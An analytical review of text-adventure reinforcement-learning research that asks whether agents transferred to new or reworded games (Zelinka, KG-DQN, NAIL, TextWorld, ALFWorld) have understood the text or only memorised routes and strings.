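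In five of the six games, the zero-shot score was close to the random score or below it. Cat Simulator 2016 is a partial exception, but one lucky agent could explain much of its higher score. The game is deterministic and the agent always took its highest-valued choice in tests, so each trained agent played the game the same way every time. Zelinka ran each experiment five times. If four of the agents had done no better than chance and one had reached the best ending by luck, the average would have been 4 points above the random score, compared with the actual difference of 6.3.

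Luck matters in these games. Zelinka reports in his master's thesis, *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games* (2018), that an agent choosing at random finished Machine of Death with a positive total in about 8 per cent of 10,000 episodes.

### Missing phrases, or different goals?

Zelinka mainly blames a lack of shared words and phrases. He argues that even where the agent knew most of a game's words, it had probably never seen them in the same combinations, which carry the meaning. The scores partly support this, since the agent beat random choice only in the two games with the most familiar vocabulary. But it knew 92 per cent of the words in The Red Hair and beat random choice there by just 1.4 points.

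The thesis gives another explanation, which would apply even if the games shared all their words. Authors write these games with different aims, and a choice that leads to a good ending in one may be a terrible idea in another. Zelinka therefore expects that even a well-trained agent would do no better than chance, on average, in a game it had never seen. If he is right, no single policy would suit all the games, and his zero-shot test was unfair in Irpan and Song's sense. The low scores would then be weak evidence about whether the agent understood the text.

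These games also have few decisions per episode, and one mistake can lead irreversibly to a bad ending. If a game requires ten correct choices in a row and the agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the good ending in only $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent, of episodes. An agent with a fair grasp of the text could therefore score almost as badly as one with none. The share of single choices it got right would have been a more sensitive measure than the final reward.

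Zelinka thought that agents would need many more games to learn from. *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021) trains models on data from 27 text games and tests them on nine others. These models predict how the game world and the list of valid actions will change after a given command, but they do not play the games.

### Did earlier training slow the agent down?

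Zelinka then let each agent train on the sixth game as well. In the four deterministic games, the agent reached the best possible reward, as it had when it trained on that game alone, but in three of the four it took longer. Zelinka suggests that the agent first had to unlearn what it had learned from the other games.

The settings he lists in the thesis offer a simpler explanation. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights, was ten times lower for the transferred agents in Saving John and Cat Simulator 2016, and a hundred times lower in Transit. The transferred agents also went on exploring for longer. Every agent began by choosing at random. For agents that started from scratch, the chance of a random choice shrank by 1 per cent after each episode, and for transferred agents by 0.1 per cent. After 250 episodes, by which time the agents trained from scratch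 had all mastered these games, those chances were

$$0.99^{250} \approx 0.08 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.999^{250} \approx 0.78.$$

The transferred agents would probably have learned more slowly under these settings even if the earlier training had done them no harm.

The comparison is fair for Machine of Death and Star Court, where the settings were the same, and earlier training seems to have hurt in both. The score fell from 15.4 to 8.7 in Machine of Death and from −2.2 to −13.3 in Star Court, slightly worse than random choice. But both games involve chance, and their results varied a lot.

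Training on all six games at once had the opposite effect in Machine of Death, where the agent averaged 21.0 out of a maximum of about 21.4. Machine of Death assigns the player one of three fates at random, and each leads to a separate story. The agent trained on this game alone had mastered two of the stories but was erratic in the third. Zelinka suspects that the simpler games reduced overfitting, because a small network that has to handle six games cannot specialise in two stories. The other games could help in this way without teaching the agent anything about what words mean.

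### Facts stored in a graph

*Playing Text-Adventure Games with Graph-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2018) introduced KG-DQN, an agent that keeps a knowledge graph of the game world, which is a set of facts in the form ⟨subject, relation, object⟩, such as ⟨chamber, has, bed stand⟩. The agent extracts these facts from each observation with a general-purpose language tool and a few hand-written rules. Facts about rooms stay in the graph when the player leaves, so the graph serves as a map and a memory.

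The graph also reduces the number of commands the agent has to consider. Each possible command gets one point for every object in it that appears in the graph, and another point if the graph contains a path from one of its objects to the other. The agent then concentrates on the commands with the most points. Suppose the agent has seen a key and a chest in different rooms, and no path in the graph connects them. "Unlock chest with key" gets two points, but would get three if the graph also contained the fact ⟨key, opens, chest⟩. "Put key in chest" would also get three, because the scoring ignores the verb.

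In their transfer study of the following year, Ammanabrolu and Riedl used this agent on two pairs of games. One pair went from a small household game generated by TextWorld to 9:05, in which an office worker has overslept and must get to work. The other went from Afflicted to Anchorhead, both horror games. Before the target game began, the agent could get help from three places besides the graph it built for itself:

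- **Seeding.** The agent started with a graph of facts taken from written guides to text adventures, including guides to a particular game or genre where these existed.
- **Question answering.** A separate system learned to answer the question "What action should be taken?" from perfect playthroughs of other games, and parts of its network became the starting point for the agent's own. For the horror pair, the playthrough came from a third game, The Lurking Horror.
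- **The source game.** The agent started the target game with the weights it had learned on the source game.

Ammanabrolu and Riedl also made the target games easier. They ended Anchorhead after the first of its three days and removed commands that this part of the game didn't need, though about 1,900 possible commands remained. They also gave the agent extra points whenever it took the same action as a walkthrough in the matching state. The original games were too hard for the agents of the time, and every agent that Hausknecht and colleagues tested scored zero in both 9:05 and Anchorhead.

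### Before and after training on the target

These are the scores in the target games with the extra rewards. The maximum was 27 in 9:05 and 43 in Anchorhead. The "early" and "final" rewards are each averaged over 50 episodes.

| Agent | 9:05, early | 9:05, final | 9:05, steps to finish | Anchorhead, early | Anchorhead, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the source game only | – | 2.5 | 1,479 | – | 3.8 |
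| Trained on the target from scratch | 0.8 | 16.5 | 1,267 | 1.0 | 6.8 |
| With question answering | 1.3 | 17.4 | 1,127 | 3.6 | 24.8 |
| With seeding | 1.4 | 16.7 | 1,393 | 1.7 | 26.6 |
| Full system | 2.7 | 19.7 | 275 | 4.1 | 39.9 |

The first row shows the zero-shot test, in which the agent scored about 9 per cent of the available points in each game. Ammanabrolu and Riedl point out that this is better than training from scratch without the walkthrough rewards, and in 9:05 the untuned agent finished in fewer steps (1,479 against 1,916). But 9:05 gives its reward only at the end, so an agent without extra rewards had almost nothing to learn from. Compared with an agent trained on the target game with the same rewards, the untuned agent scored far less in 9:05 and a little over half as much in Anchorhead.

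We also don't know how many points an agent would get by acting at random, which makes 2.5 and 3.8 hard to interpret. Most of the points come from matching one walkthrough, so an agent that made sensible progress by a different route would get little credit.

The full system did best on every measure. Ammanabrolu and Riedl also report that 50 episodes on the source game followed by 50 on the target gave better results than over 150 episodes on the target alone, so the advantage remains even when the source training is counted.

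### How much came from the source game?

The full system combines seeding, question answering and source training, so its 39.9 points in Anchorhead do not measure what the agent learned from Afflicted. In agents that had not played Afflicted, seeding alone raised the final score from 6.8 to 26.6, and question answering alone raised it to 24.8.

An agent with seeding and question answering but no source training would have shown how much training on Afflicted contributed, but Ammanabrolu and Riedl do not report one. If adding question answering to a seeded agent does no harm, that agent would have scored at least 26.6. Training on Afflicted then added at most 13.3 points beyond the other help, out of a total gain of 33.1. It may have added much less, because question answering could have raised the seeded agent's score.

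The agent trained from scratch got stuck in Anchorhead at about 7 points, where the player has to enter "look up Verlac" at a filing cabinet, although the name Verlac had not come up before. Ammanabrolu and Riedl explain that without seeding or question answering, the agent could not narrow down the commands enough to find this one. The seeded agent and the agent with question answering both got past this point, the latter with help from a different game. A guide to Anchorhead itself might well have mentioned the name, which would have made the seeded agent's success less impressive.

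In 9:05 the source game looks more important. The full system finished in 275 steps. Question answering alone reduced the number of steps only from 1,267 to 1,127, and seeding alone increased it. Source training may have made the difference, or the two other kinds of help may work much better together than apart. The final scores differ by only about three points, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

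The walkthrough rewards complicate all the comparisons. During training on the target game, the agent received them when it made the right move in the right place, so it could collect nearly all of these points by memorising the walkthrough one step at a time.

### How far fixed habits go

An agent can make some progress in a new game without having learned anything from an old one. The clearest example is NAIL, the only entrant in the text-adventure contest to beat random commands. *NAIL* (Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues, 2019) describes the agent as a collection of hand-written modules that compete for control. When the agent enters a room, one module types "take all" and another examines every noun in the description. A third tries verbs on the objects it has found, and a fourth walks to another room when nothing else looks promising.

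One small module enters "turn on" whenever the text contains "pitch black" or "too dark to see". It would do nothing if the game printed "You cannot see a thing down here" instead, even though its behaviour in the cellar of Zork I looks like knowledge of what a lantern is for.

Only two parts of NAIL learned from data, and neither learned by playing for points. One is a classifier that uses the game's reply to predict whether a command worked, trained on about 2,000 labelled replies. The other is a simple language model built from the titles of web pages, which ranks "open the door" above "open the torch".

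Hausknecht, Loynd and colleagues switched the modules on one at a time and measured the average score across Jericho's games:

| Modules in use | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|
| None, only "look" | 0.5% |
| Walking | 1.2% |
| and taking everything | 1.6% |
| and examining objects | 2.6% |
| and trying verbs on them | 3.5% |

Nearly half of the final figure therefore came from walking around and picking things up, with hardly any use of the descriptions.

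In the main Jericho comparison, NAIL averaged 4.9 per cent, against 1.8 for random commands and 10.7 for the DRRN. NAIL played only one episode of 1,000 steps per game and had neither the DRRN's list of valid actions nor its long training. In Zork III, NAIL scored 1.8 points, compared with about 1 for the inverse-dynamics agent transferred from Zork I. The two experiments differed in many ways, but the transferred agent's score does not show that it needed to understand the game, because NAIL scored higher with fixed rules.

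NAIL's Jericho scores slightly overstate how well it plays unfamiliar games, because its designers developed it on these games, including Zork III. It scored 2.2 times as much as random commands on the 56 games used in development, but only 1.5 times as much on the contest's 20 unseen games.

NAIL's scores are now far below the best. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced *TALES*, a benchmark that includes 54 Jericho games, played without a list of valid actions. In results they have since added, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 24.9 per cent after 100 steps and 66.9 per cent after 500. The model had already learned about many of the games, and even their solutions, from its training text, so these are not scores on unseen games in NAIL's sense.

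### Learning faster and arriving competent

These two kinds of transfer gave very different results on The Red Hair. With no training on the game, Zelinka's agent scored −10.0, barely better than random choice. Once training began, the same agent found the best ending immediately, even though its learning rate was ten times lower than that of the agent trained from scratch. Zelinka credits the familiar vocabulary. The agent didn't know what to do at first, but it already had word vectors that made the right choices easy to learn. This is only one game, with just 18 states.

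Learning a new game faster is weaker evidence against memorising than playing it well from the start, because an agent can simply become faster at memorising. Suppose that one command out of 1,900 earns a reward in some room. An agent that tries them in random order needs about 950 attempts on average to find it. If a knowledge graph narrows the choice to 50 commands, including the right one, the agent needs about 25. Either agent then stores the command and repeats it in every later episode. The second has carried something useful over to the new game, but it may still end up with a lookup table. Memorising is a less likely explanation when an agent picks the right command on its first visit, with nothing stored about the room.

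*Meta-TTL* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolates the speed of learning almost completely. The language model Gemini 3 Flash played each game six times, and after each episode GPT-5 read what had happened and rewrote the player's instructions for the next one. GPT-5 had its own instructions on how to learn from an episode, which the researchers improved by trial and error on Detective, Zork I and Temple, then tested on three other games. Because GPT-5 writes nothing until the first episode is over, its improved instructions cannot affect how well the player does in that first episode.

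| Average score over six episodes | Balances | Library | Zork III |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting between episodes | 7.3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewriting, original instructions | 10.0 | 12.0 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting, improved instructions | 13.7 | 15.3 | 2.9 |

The improved instructions worked better than the original ones in all three games, and the advantage grew from episode to episode. The improvement that carried over was a better way of learning from mistakes, possibly including a better way of noting which commands had worked. In Zork III the benefit was small. The player did worse with the original instructions than with no help from GPT-5, and only about 0.4 points better than with no help when it used the improved ones.

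## Training on many generated games and testing on new ones

Zelinka's agents learned from only five games, which had different authors, aims and vocabularies. A program that generates games can supply hundreds that follow the same rules, so a single policy can in principle suit them all. Researchers train an agent on some of these games and test it, with no further training, on others it has never played. Agents have done well on such tests. One did almost perfectly, but it used a rule for turning corners that needs very little reading.

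### How TextWorld generates a family of games

Most of these studies use TextWorld, the generator that Côté and colleagues built. The researcher chooses the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the style of the text. TextWorld then makes a game in four stages:

1. It lays out a map by taking a random walk on a grid.
2. It scatters objects across the rooms, some of them inside or on top of others.
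3. It builds a quest, which is a chain of commands where each makes the next one possible. It can work backwards from the ending. For a quest that ends with eating an apple, it puts the apple in the player's hands, then moves it into a fridge, then closes the fridge. The player has to open the fridge, take the apple and eat it.
4. It describes the result by filling in sentence templates with names from a list.

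Every game has a solution, because TextWorld builds the quest out of legal moves. New random choices change the map, the names and the quest, but a key still opens a lock and food is still edible. Researchers can also make the test games longer or larger than any in training.

### Five hundred mazes

In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) used TextWorld to make Coin Collector, a set of games in which the player starts at one end of a chain of rooms and has to take a coin at the other. The only commands are "take coin" and moves in the four compass directions. Each game's level is the length of its shortest solution. Easy games have no dead ends, while hard games have two attached to each room along the route.

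The agents received each observation with their previous command, and some also had a memory of earlier steps. In training, they earned a bonus for each observation they hadn't yet seen in that episode. Madotto and colleagues note that agents without such a bonus never found the coin in hard games. The bonus doesn't require any reading, since it depends only on whether the exact text has appeared before.

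Yuan and colleagues trained agents on sets of 1 to 500 games, all at level 10, and tested them on unseen games at levels 5 to 30. The test games shared no descriptions or shortest routes with the training games, and the agents neither learned nor received the bonus during the test.

After training on 500 easy games, agents with and without memory almost perfectly solved unseen easy games at level 30. The routes in these games were three times as long as any in training, so the agents could not have solved them just by repeating a stored sequence of commands. With fewer training games, the agents with memory generalised better than those without.

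The hard games produced more overfitting. All the agents could memorise the 500 training games, but their scores on new games eventually fell while their training scores kept rising. Yuan and colleagues used ten further games to pick the best point in each agent's training. Even then, only some of the agents generalised well. The agent that came close to a perfect score had no memory beyond its previous command.

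### Turning right in every room

To find out how this agent managed, Yuan and colleagues looked at pairs of consecutive commands. Apart from backing out of dead ends, it always tried the exits in anti-clockwise order. In a hard game, every room along the route has exits in all four directions, so the whole strategy fits in a small table:

| Previous command | Door the agent came in by | Next command |
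|---|---|---|
| go north | south | go east |
| go east | west | go south |
| go south | north | go west |
| go west | east | go north |

Each row is a right turn, so the agent explores like a person walking through a maze with one hand on the wall. Suppose it goes north into a room where the route continues west. It tries east, finds a dead end and returns with "go west". The table then gives "go north", which leads to another dead end. The agent returns with "go south", and the table gives "go west", the right way on. It doesn't have to remember which exits it has tried, because its last command always determines the next one.

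The strategy also fits within the test's limit of 200 commands. Two dead ends add at most four commands per room, so a level-30 game takes at most about 30 × 5 = 150 commands.

This agent had not memorised its training games, and its strategy works on every map without loops. But it only needs the text to work out whether a room is a dead end and whether it contains the coin, and a few recurring words would probably be enough for both. Its success on unseen games therefore showed that it had learned something general, though mostly about mazes.

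A loop would trap an agent that always turns right. If four rooms form a square, the agent can go north, east, south and west forever without trying an exit on the outside. Yuan and colleagues planned to add loops for this reason.

Models that read well can also fail in these mazes. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on a 40-room version of Coin Collector with a shortest route of 20 steps. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the paper's text-game tests, found the coin in one of 20 attempts. It could read far better than the small networks but, unlike them, had not practised on hundreds of mazes.

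### Cooking from a new recipe

Cooking games make it harder for an agent to ignore the text. Microsoft released 4,440 of them for a competition called First TextWorld Problems. According to *LeDeepChef* (Adolphs and Hofmann, 2019), the player has to find a cookbook, collect the ingredients it lists, prepare each one as directed, and then make and eat the meal. The rooms, objects and recipe vary from game to game.

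The recipe's directions matter because a mistake can ruin an ingredient and end the game. *TextWorldExpress* (2022) describes a version with three ways to cut food (slice, dice or chop) and three ways to heat it (fry, roast or barbecue). If an ingredient needs both, an agent that ignored the recipe would guess correctly one time in nine.

Adolphs and Hofmann's agent, LeDeepChef, came second in the competition, which tested agents on games they had never seen. It included a separate network that compared the recipe with the inventory to identify which directions the player still had to carry out. Adolphs and Hofmann trained this network on labelled examples, adding many foods from an outside database. The agent learned to apply directions to unfamiliar ingredients, but it learned this from the labelled examples rather than from the game's rewards.

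Yin and May (2019), in *Learn How to Cook a New Recipe in a New House*, relied more on rewards. They trained a DRRN on most of the competition's games and held back two test sets of 222 games each. The agent chose from a list of valid actions. Its scores on the test games, as percentages of the available points, were:

| Agent | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 | 14 |
| Trained on all games at once | 50 | 54 |
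| Trained on easy games first | 64 | 64 |
| The same, with extra exploration during the test | 72 | 68 |

All the trained agents did far better than random choice. The agent trained on easy games first scored 96 and 100 in the easiest games, which had one room and one ingredient, but only 46 and 43 in games with twelve rooms. The extra exploration favoured actions that the agent had tried less often in similar situations. This raised the scores without changing what the agent had learned, so the agent must have lost some points by getting stuck rather than by misreading.

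The test games also had much in common with the training games. The competition's games come in 222 types, such as those with three ingredients and nine rooms. Each test set contained one game of each type, and the training set contained about 16 others of each type. All the six-room games used the same six rooms, in varying arrangements.

Yin and May also found direct evidence of memorising. They distinguish universal knowledge, such as that frying requires a stove, from instance knowledge, such as that the kitchen is east of the bedroom in one house. An agent that used the compass directions it had learned scored 50 and 52 on the two test sets. When the agent decided only whether to move and the direction was chosen at random, it scored 55 and 57. Even after training on thousands of games, the agent's learned directions worked less well than random ones in new houses.

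Labelling each direction with the room it led to gave scores of 55 and 58 and helped most in the largest houses. The agent could get these labels in an unfamiliar house by using the first 50 of its 100 steps to wander at random.

### From cooking to treasure hunting

The following year, the same researchers trained agents on cooking games and then tested them on 208 treasure-hunting games with no further training (Yin and May, 2020, *Zero-Shot Learning of Text Adventure Games with Sentence-Level Semantics*). The player had to find a particular object and do something with it, such as take a chocolate bar from a chest and eat it. These games contained 456 objects and other entities that never appear in the cooking games.

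A standard Q-learning agent scored 53 and 52 per cent on two sets of unseen cooking games, but only 24 per cent on the treasure hunts. The best agent scored 57 and 59 per cent on the cooking games and 42 per cent on the treasure hunts. It was also trained to judge whether two histories of play had led to the same state. For example, walking into a wall three times leaves the player in the same place as walking into it once.

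The extra task alone did not produce the jump from 24 to 42. An agent that had the task but was otherwise like the standard one scored only 21 per cent on the treasure hunts. The best agent also calculated each Q-value as the sum of two parts, only one of which used the same representation of the game as the extra task. This kept the task from conflicting with rewards that depend on the history of play, such as a small penalty for every step. Together, the two changes seem to have taught the agent something useful beyond cooking, but this may not have been the meaning of words. Yin and May counted two states as the same if the room description and inventory matched exactly. An agent could learn to judge this by finding the latest description in a long history and comparing the text, a skill that would also help it avoid going round in circles.

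The agent's design would have made it hard to use new words. It had separate word vectors for game text and for commands, and training does not adjust the vectors of words that do not appear in training. If "chocolate" was new, the agent could not match the word in its instructions to the same word in a command.

Yin and May do not report a random agent's score for the treasure hunts, and it might not have been low. Côté and colleagues ran a random agent on similar games, where it scored 1 for picking up the right object, -1 for the wrong object and 0 for running out of steps. It averaged between 0.21 and 0.39 in the medium and hard games when choosing from a list of valid actions, so it must have found the right object in at least 21 to 39 per cent of games. It had up to 1,000 steps, compared with 100 for Yin and May's agents, but it typically finished in about 40 to 110.

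### The number of training games

An agent that memorises should score lower on its training games as the training set grows, because it has more to store. If it starts to learn general rules instead, its score on new games should rise. Either change can narrow the gap between the two scores, but only the higher score on new games is an improvement.

Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Language Learning by Question Answering*, had agents explore a generated house and then answer a question about it. They used training sets of 1 to 500 games, as well as an unlimited supply in which a game was unlikely to appear twice. The possible games numbered more than $10^{40}$, even with a fixed map of six rooms. These are the percentages of correct answers for one of their agents:

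| Training games | Location questions, training | Location questions, new games | Attribute questions, training | Attribute questions, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2 | 12.2 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 18.0 | 100 | 51.8 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 19.4 | 83.8 | 49.8 |
| 500 | 43.0 | 22.4 | 70.0 | 53.4 |
| Unlimited | 30.0 | 21.6 | 56.2 | 51.4 |

Location questions ask where an object is, and random answers were right 2.7 per cent of the time. Attribute questions ask for a yes or no about an object with a made-up name, such as "Is ghargh edible?" The agent is supposed to find the ghargh and try to eat it. When trained on ten games or fewer, the agent answered every attribute question in those games correctly but gathered almost none of the evidence it needed. It had memorised the answers, and in new games it did no better than random guessing.

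On location questions, agents trained on 500 games did better on new games than agents trained on one, but the gap between training and test scores narrowed mostly because training scores fell. A gap of about 8 points remained even with an unlimited supply of training games. Memorised answers can hardly explain that gap, since the agent almost never saw the same game twice, so a gap of this size in another experiment doesn't prove that an agent memorised answers.

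Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games*, compared 20 training games with 100, using cooking games at four levels of difficulty and a mixture of all four. An agent that used only the text scored these percentages of the available points:

| Difficulty | 20 games, training | 20 games, new | 100 games, training | 100 games, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
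| 1 | 90.8 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 62.5 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 26.0 | 33.2 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 69.3 | 16.7 | 66.1 | 38.3 |
| 4 | 31.5 | 18.2 | 31.9 | 17.7 |
| Mixed | 61.2 | 27.9 | 55.2 | 34.6 |

At level 1, the gap shrank from about 25 points to 1 only because the agent got worse at the training games. It played new games no better than before. At level 3, its score on new games more than doubled while its training score hardly changed, so the larger training set did help it generalise there.

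Adhikari and colleagues also gave an agent the true state of the game as a graph of facts, such as which room the carrot is in and whether it is sliced. With 20 training games at level 1, this agent scored at least 96 per cent in training but only 48.7 per cent on new games. With 100 training games, it scored 95.0 per cent on new games. Knowing the exact state did not prevent overfitting to 20 games, but it let the agent benefit from the other 80 in a way the text-only agent could not.

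The agent that Adhikari and colleagues proposed has to build its own graph from the text. On new games, its best version scored an average of 24.2 per cent higher than the text-only agent in relative terms. The text-only agent averaged about 34 per cent of the maximum score, and the graph-building agent about 39. Much of the relative gain came from level 3 with 20 training games, where the text-only agent scored 16.7 and the graph-building agent 41.7.

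### Familiar sentences and a familiar recipe

When agents are tested on newly generated games, a memorised trajectory is of little use because the map and the quest are new. A lookup table that needs an exact match for the whole observation will usually fail too. *Situated Dialogue Learning through Procedural Environment Generation* (2021) goes further, arguing that training on generated environments makes it effectively impossible to memorise trajectories. That is too strong for a finite training set, given that agents memorised 500 hard mazes.

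Smaller pieces of text do recur, however. TextWorld has about 500 templates for describing rooms and objects, and the example games printed in different papers overlap. The kitchen descriptions in a game from Adolphs and Hofmann and one from Yuan and colleagues both include "You see a closed oven." Both games also respond to a successful "eat" command with "Not bad", as does an example from Côté and colleagues. An agent that treated each sentence as an arbitrary code, without understanding its words, could therefore reuse what it had learned about many of these sentences in new games. Yuan and colleagues suggest having people paraphrase the questions to make the language more varied, but this would leave the game's own sentences unchanged. Other researchers have changed the names of objects in household games.

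The templates also contain clues that a human-written game would not. In TextWorld, a key always shares an adjective with whatever it opens, so a red key opens a red chest. An agent can pick the right key by matching the adjectives, without knowing what "red" means or what a key does.

The cooking games share a plot as well. The player always collects the ingredients, cuts and heats them as directed, prepares the meal and eats it. *TextWorldExpress* also places ingredients in standard locations, such as a fridge or a garden. An agent can learn this routine once and fill in the details from each cookbook. It then has to know that "fry" means using the stove and "roast" means using the oven, which takes some real understanding of the game, but only a little.

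An agent that follows the routine too closely can lose some cooking games. In Adolphs and Hofmann's example, the recipe calls for a sliced, fried pepper, and the pepper on the counter is already sliced and fried. Frying it again would burn it and lose the game. As with the decoy key, the routine and the text lead to different actions, so separate scores for these games would be better evidence of reading than an average over all games. Yin and May break their scores down only by the number of ingredients and rooms.

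## Keeping the game and changing its words

Researchers can also test an agent on its own training game after rewriting the text. The map, puzzles and rewards stay the same, so the same actions still win. If the agent fails, the cause can't be a change in goals, as it may have been for Zelinka's agents. An agent that uses meaning should play about as well as before, while one that has stored values for exact strings should play much worse.

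Rewording only the observations doesn't catch every agent that memorises. An agent that replays a fixed sequence of commands ignores the observations, so its score doesn't change. To detect it, researchers also have to reword the commands and make the game reject the old ones.

Gruppi and colleagues ran a test of this kind on Zork I and a related one on household games. Their agents resembled the DRRN, chose from a list of actions, and differed only in how they turned text into vectors. One used hash encoding. Another used GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from ordinary text, in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. The rest used a language model such as ALBERT or RoBERTa, which had already learned a lot about words by filling in gaps in ordinary text. The language model stayed frozen in some runs and was fine-tuned in others, meaning that training on the game's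 rewards adjusted its weights along with the rest of the agent's.

### Tidying up unfamiliar objects

The household games come from TextWorld Commonsense, which Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Text-based RL Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*. The player has to put objects where they belong, such as an apple in the refrigerator. The training games use two thirds of the 190 kinds of object. Both test sets contain new games, one with the same objects and the other with the remaining third. Comparing results on the two sets shows how much an agent depends on familiar vocabulary, although the second set is not simply the training games reworded.

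In games of medium difficulty, with two or three objects in one room, Gruppi and colleagues found these normalised scores:

| Encoder | Familiar objects | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Frozen ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.53 |

With familiar objects, the hashed agent did as well as the one with GloVe, much as hashing had done little harm in Jericho. With new objects, its score fell by three quarters, to 0.15. There was no random agent for comparison, so this may be no better than chance. If the agent has never seen a whisk, "take dirty whisk from ladderback chair" becomes a code it has never seen, and it can only guess. A language model already represents "whisk" as similar to other kitchen tools, so an agent that uses one can put the whisk where it learned to put those.

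ALBERT's almost perfect result doesn't hold at the other levels of difficulty. With new objects, its score fell from 0.96 to 0.64 in the easy games and from 0.41 to 0.16 in the hard ones. The agent with GloVe scored 0.26 in the hard games with new objects, more than any of the four frozen language models. In the same comparison, a plain DRRN's score fell only from 0.60 to 0.55 at medium difficulty, so an agent can cope with new objects without a large language model. Habits may help, because the verbs and the furniture stay the same and "take" is often a good first move.

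### Zork I in other words

In the other test, Gruppi and colleagues trained agents on the original text of Zork I and then had them play two reworded versions. They made one version with BART, a language model set up to paraphrase, and the second by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms from the WordNet database. They reworded the observations, the inventory and the commands.

The agent with a frozen RoBERTa scored about as well as it had on the original text. The agent with a fine-tuned RoBERTa did worse than before, and the hashed agent could not score at all.

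The hashed agent's failure follows from its design, but it also shows that the reworded games kept too little of the original text for exact matching to earn points. The fine-tuned agent's result is more informative because that agent started with the same language model as the frozen one. Training on Zork I therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to recognise a familiar situation described in new words.

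However, the fine-tuned agents had also scored much lower than the frozen ones on the original text during training, so the decline on the reworded games may be partly due to poor learning in general.

### How "bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen"

Gruppi and colleagues call the damage semantic degeneration. A language model learns relationships between words from ordinary text, and training on a game's rewards overwrites them with relationships that hold only in that game. They plotted RoBERTa's word vectors before and after fine-tuning on Zork I. "Bloody axe" moved towards "kitchen", because the two terms occur together in a rewarded sequence early in the game. "Egg" and "nest", which also occur in a rewarded sequence, moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses.

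Merging phrases that lead to the same reward does no harm in Zork I, but in a game where a bloody axe appears in a barn, the agent might treat the barn like a kitchen. Yao and colleagues attributed the normal DRRN's poor transfer to Zork III to a similar kind of overfitting. However, that agent had learned its English from the game alone, while RoBERTa had been pretrained on English and then lost some of that knowledge.

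Fine-tuning could also lower the scores even if it preserved every relationship between words, because the rest of the agent has to learn from vectors that keep changing, as in a normal DRRN. The t-SNE plot can't distinguish this effect from a loss of meaning. Researchers could freeze the fine-tuned encoder, train a new scoring network on the original text, and then reword the game. If the new agent played the original well but not the reworded version, lost meaning would be the more likely cause.

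### How a memorised route can survive

The frozen agent's success rules out a table that needs exact matches, but not a table with looser matching. Suppose that rewording an observation and its commands moves their vectors by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the scoring network's output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Each Q-value then changes by at most $L\varepsilon$. In the worst case the best command loses that much and its closest rival gains as much, so if the best command originally led by a margin $m$, it stays ahead whenever

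$$2L\varepsilon < m.$$

In the living room of Zork I, "down" led the next best command by about 6. If $L$ were 10, the agent would still prefer "down" after any rewording that moved the vectors by less than 0.3. It would go down, as before, because doing so had led to reward at this point. The agent has to treat "carpet" like "rug", but it doesn't have to know why anyone would look under one. RoBERTa could already treat the two words alike before it was given any text from Zork.

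A rewording test can therefore show that an agent can handle synonyms without showing that it understands the game. A harder version would also change a fact, for example by removing the lantern, and check whether the agent changed its plan.

Automatic rewording can also make a game unfair. If it uses WordNet to replace both "sword" and "knife" with the more general "weapon", even a perfect reader can't tell them apart, and a paraphrase might drop the half-sentence that mentions a trap door. Gruppi and colleagues don't report having people check the reworded text. The frozen agent's steady score suggests the new text kept most of what that agent needed, but an agent following a memorised route needs only enough to recognise where it is.

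### Renaming the commands

More recent studies have reworded games for agents that are language models. Most of them use ALFWorld, a collection of text games about household tasks such as "put a book in sidetable". Many of these agents are smaller models trained to reproduce a stronger model's trajectories in the games.

Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, tested agents under five changes to the ALFWorld set-up. Four of the changes reworded the commands but kept their meaning. The fifth changed no wording. It took the ALFWorld data out of the agents' training, after which AgentGym completed only 5.9 per cent of tasks and Agent-FLAN 1.5 per cent. These are the percentages of tasks that four agents based on Llama 3 8B completed with the original commands and under the four rewordings:

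| Agent | Trained on ALFWorld | Original commands | Worst rewording | Average of four rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | No | 22.4 | 17.9 | 20.9 |
| AgentGym | Yes | 61.9 | 29.1 | 37.5 |
| Agent-FLAN | Yes | 67.2 | 21.6 | 38.2 |
| AgentRefine | No | 44.8 | 45.5 | 50.4 |

Both agents trained on ALFWorld lost more than 20 points on average, but they still did much better on average than Llama 3 8B Instruct. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that these agents had only memorised which action goes with which observation. AgentRefine learned from invented environments in which the player makes mistakes and corrects them. Its scores held steady, but this is less impressive than it seems because it had never trained on ALFWorld and so had no ALFWorld commands to memorise.

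Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, compared the same models before and after imitation training. They renamed the actions in 16 environments, using either synonyms or meaningless symbols, and kept a description of what each action does. The results for ALFWorld were:

| Model | Untrained: original | Untrained: synonyms | Untrained: symbols | Trained: original | Trained: synonyms | Trained: symbols |
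|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5 | 25 | 27 | 46 | 31.5 | 13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 47 | 52 | 51 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 50.5 | 49 | 45 | 55 | 44 | 36 |

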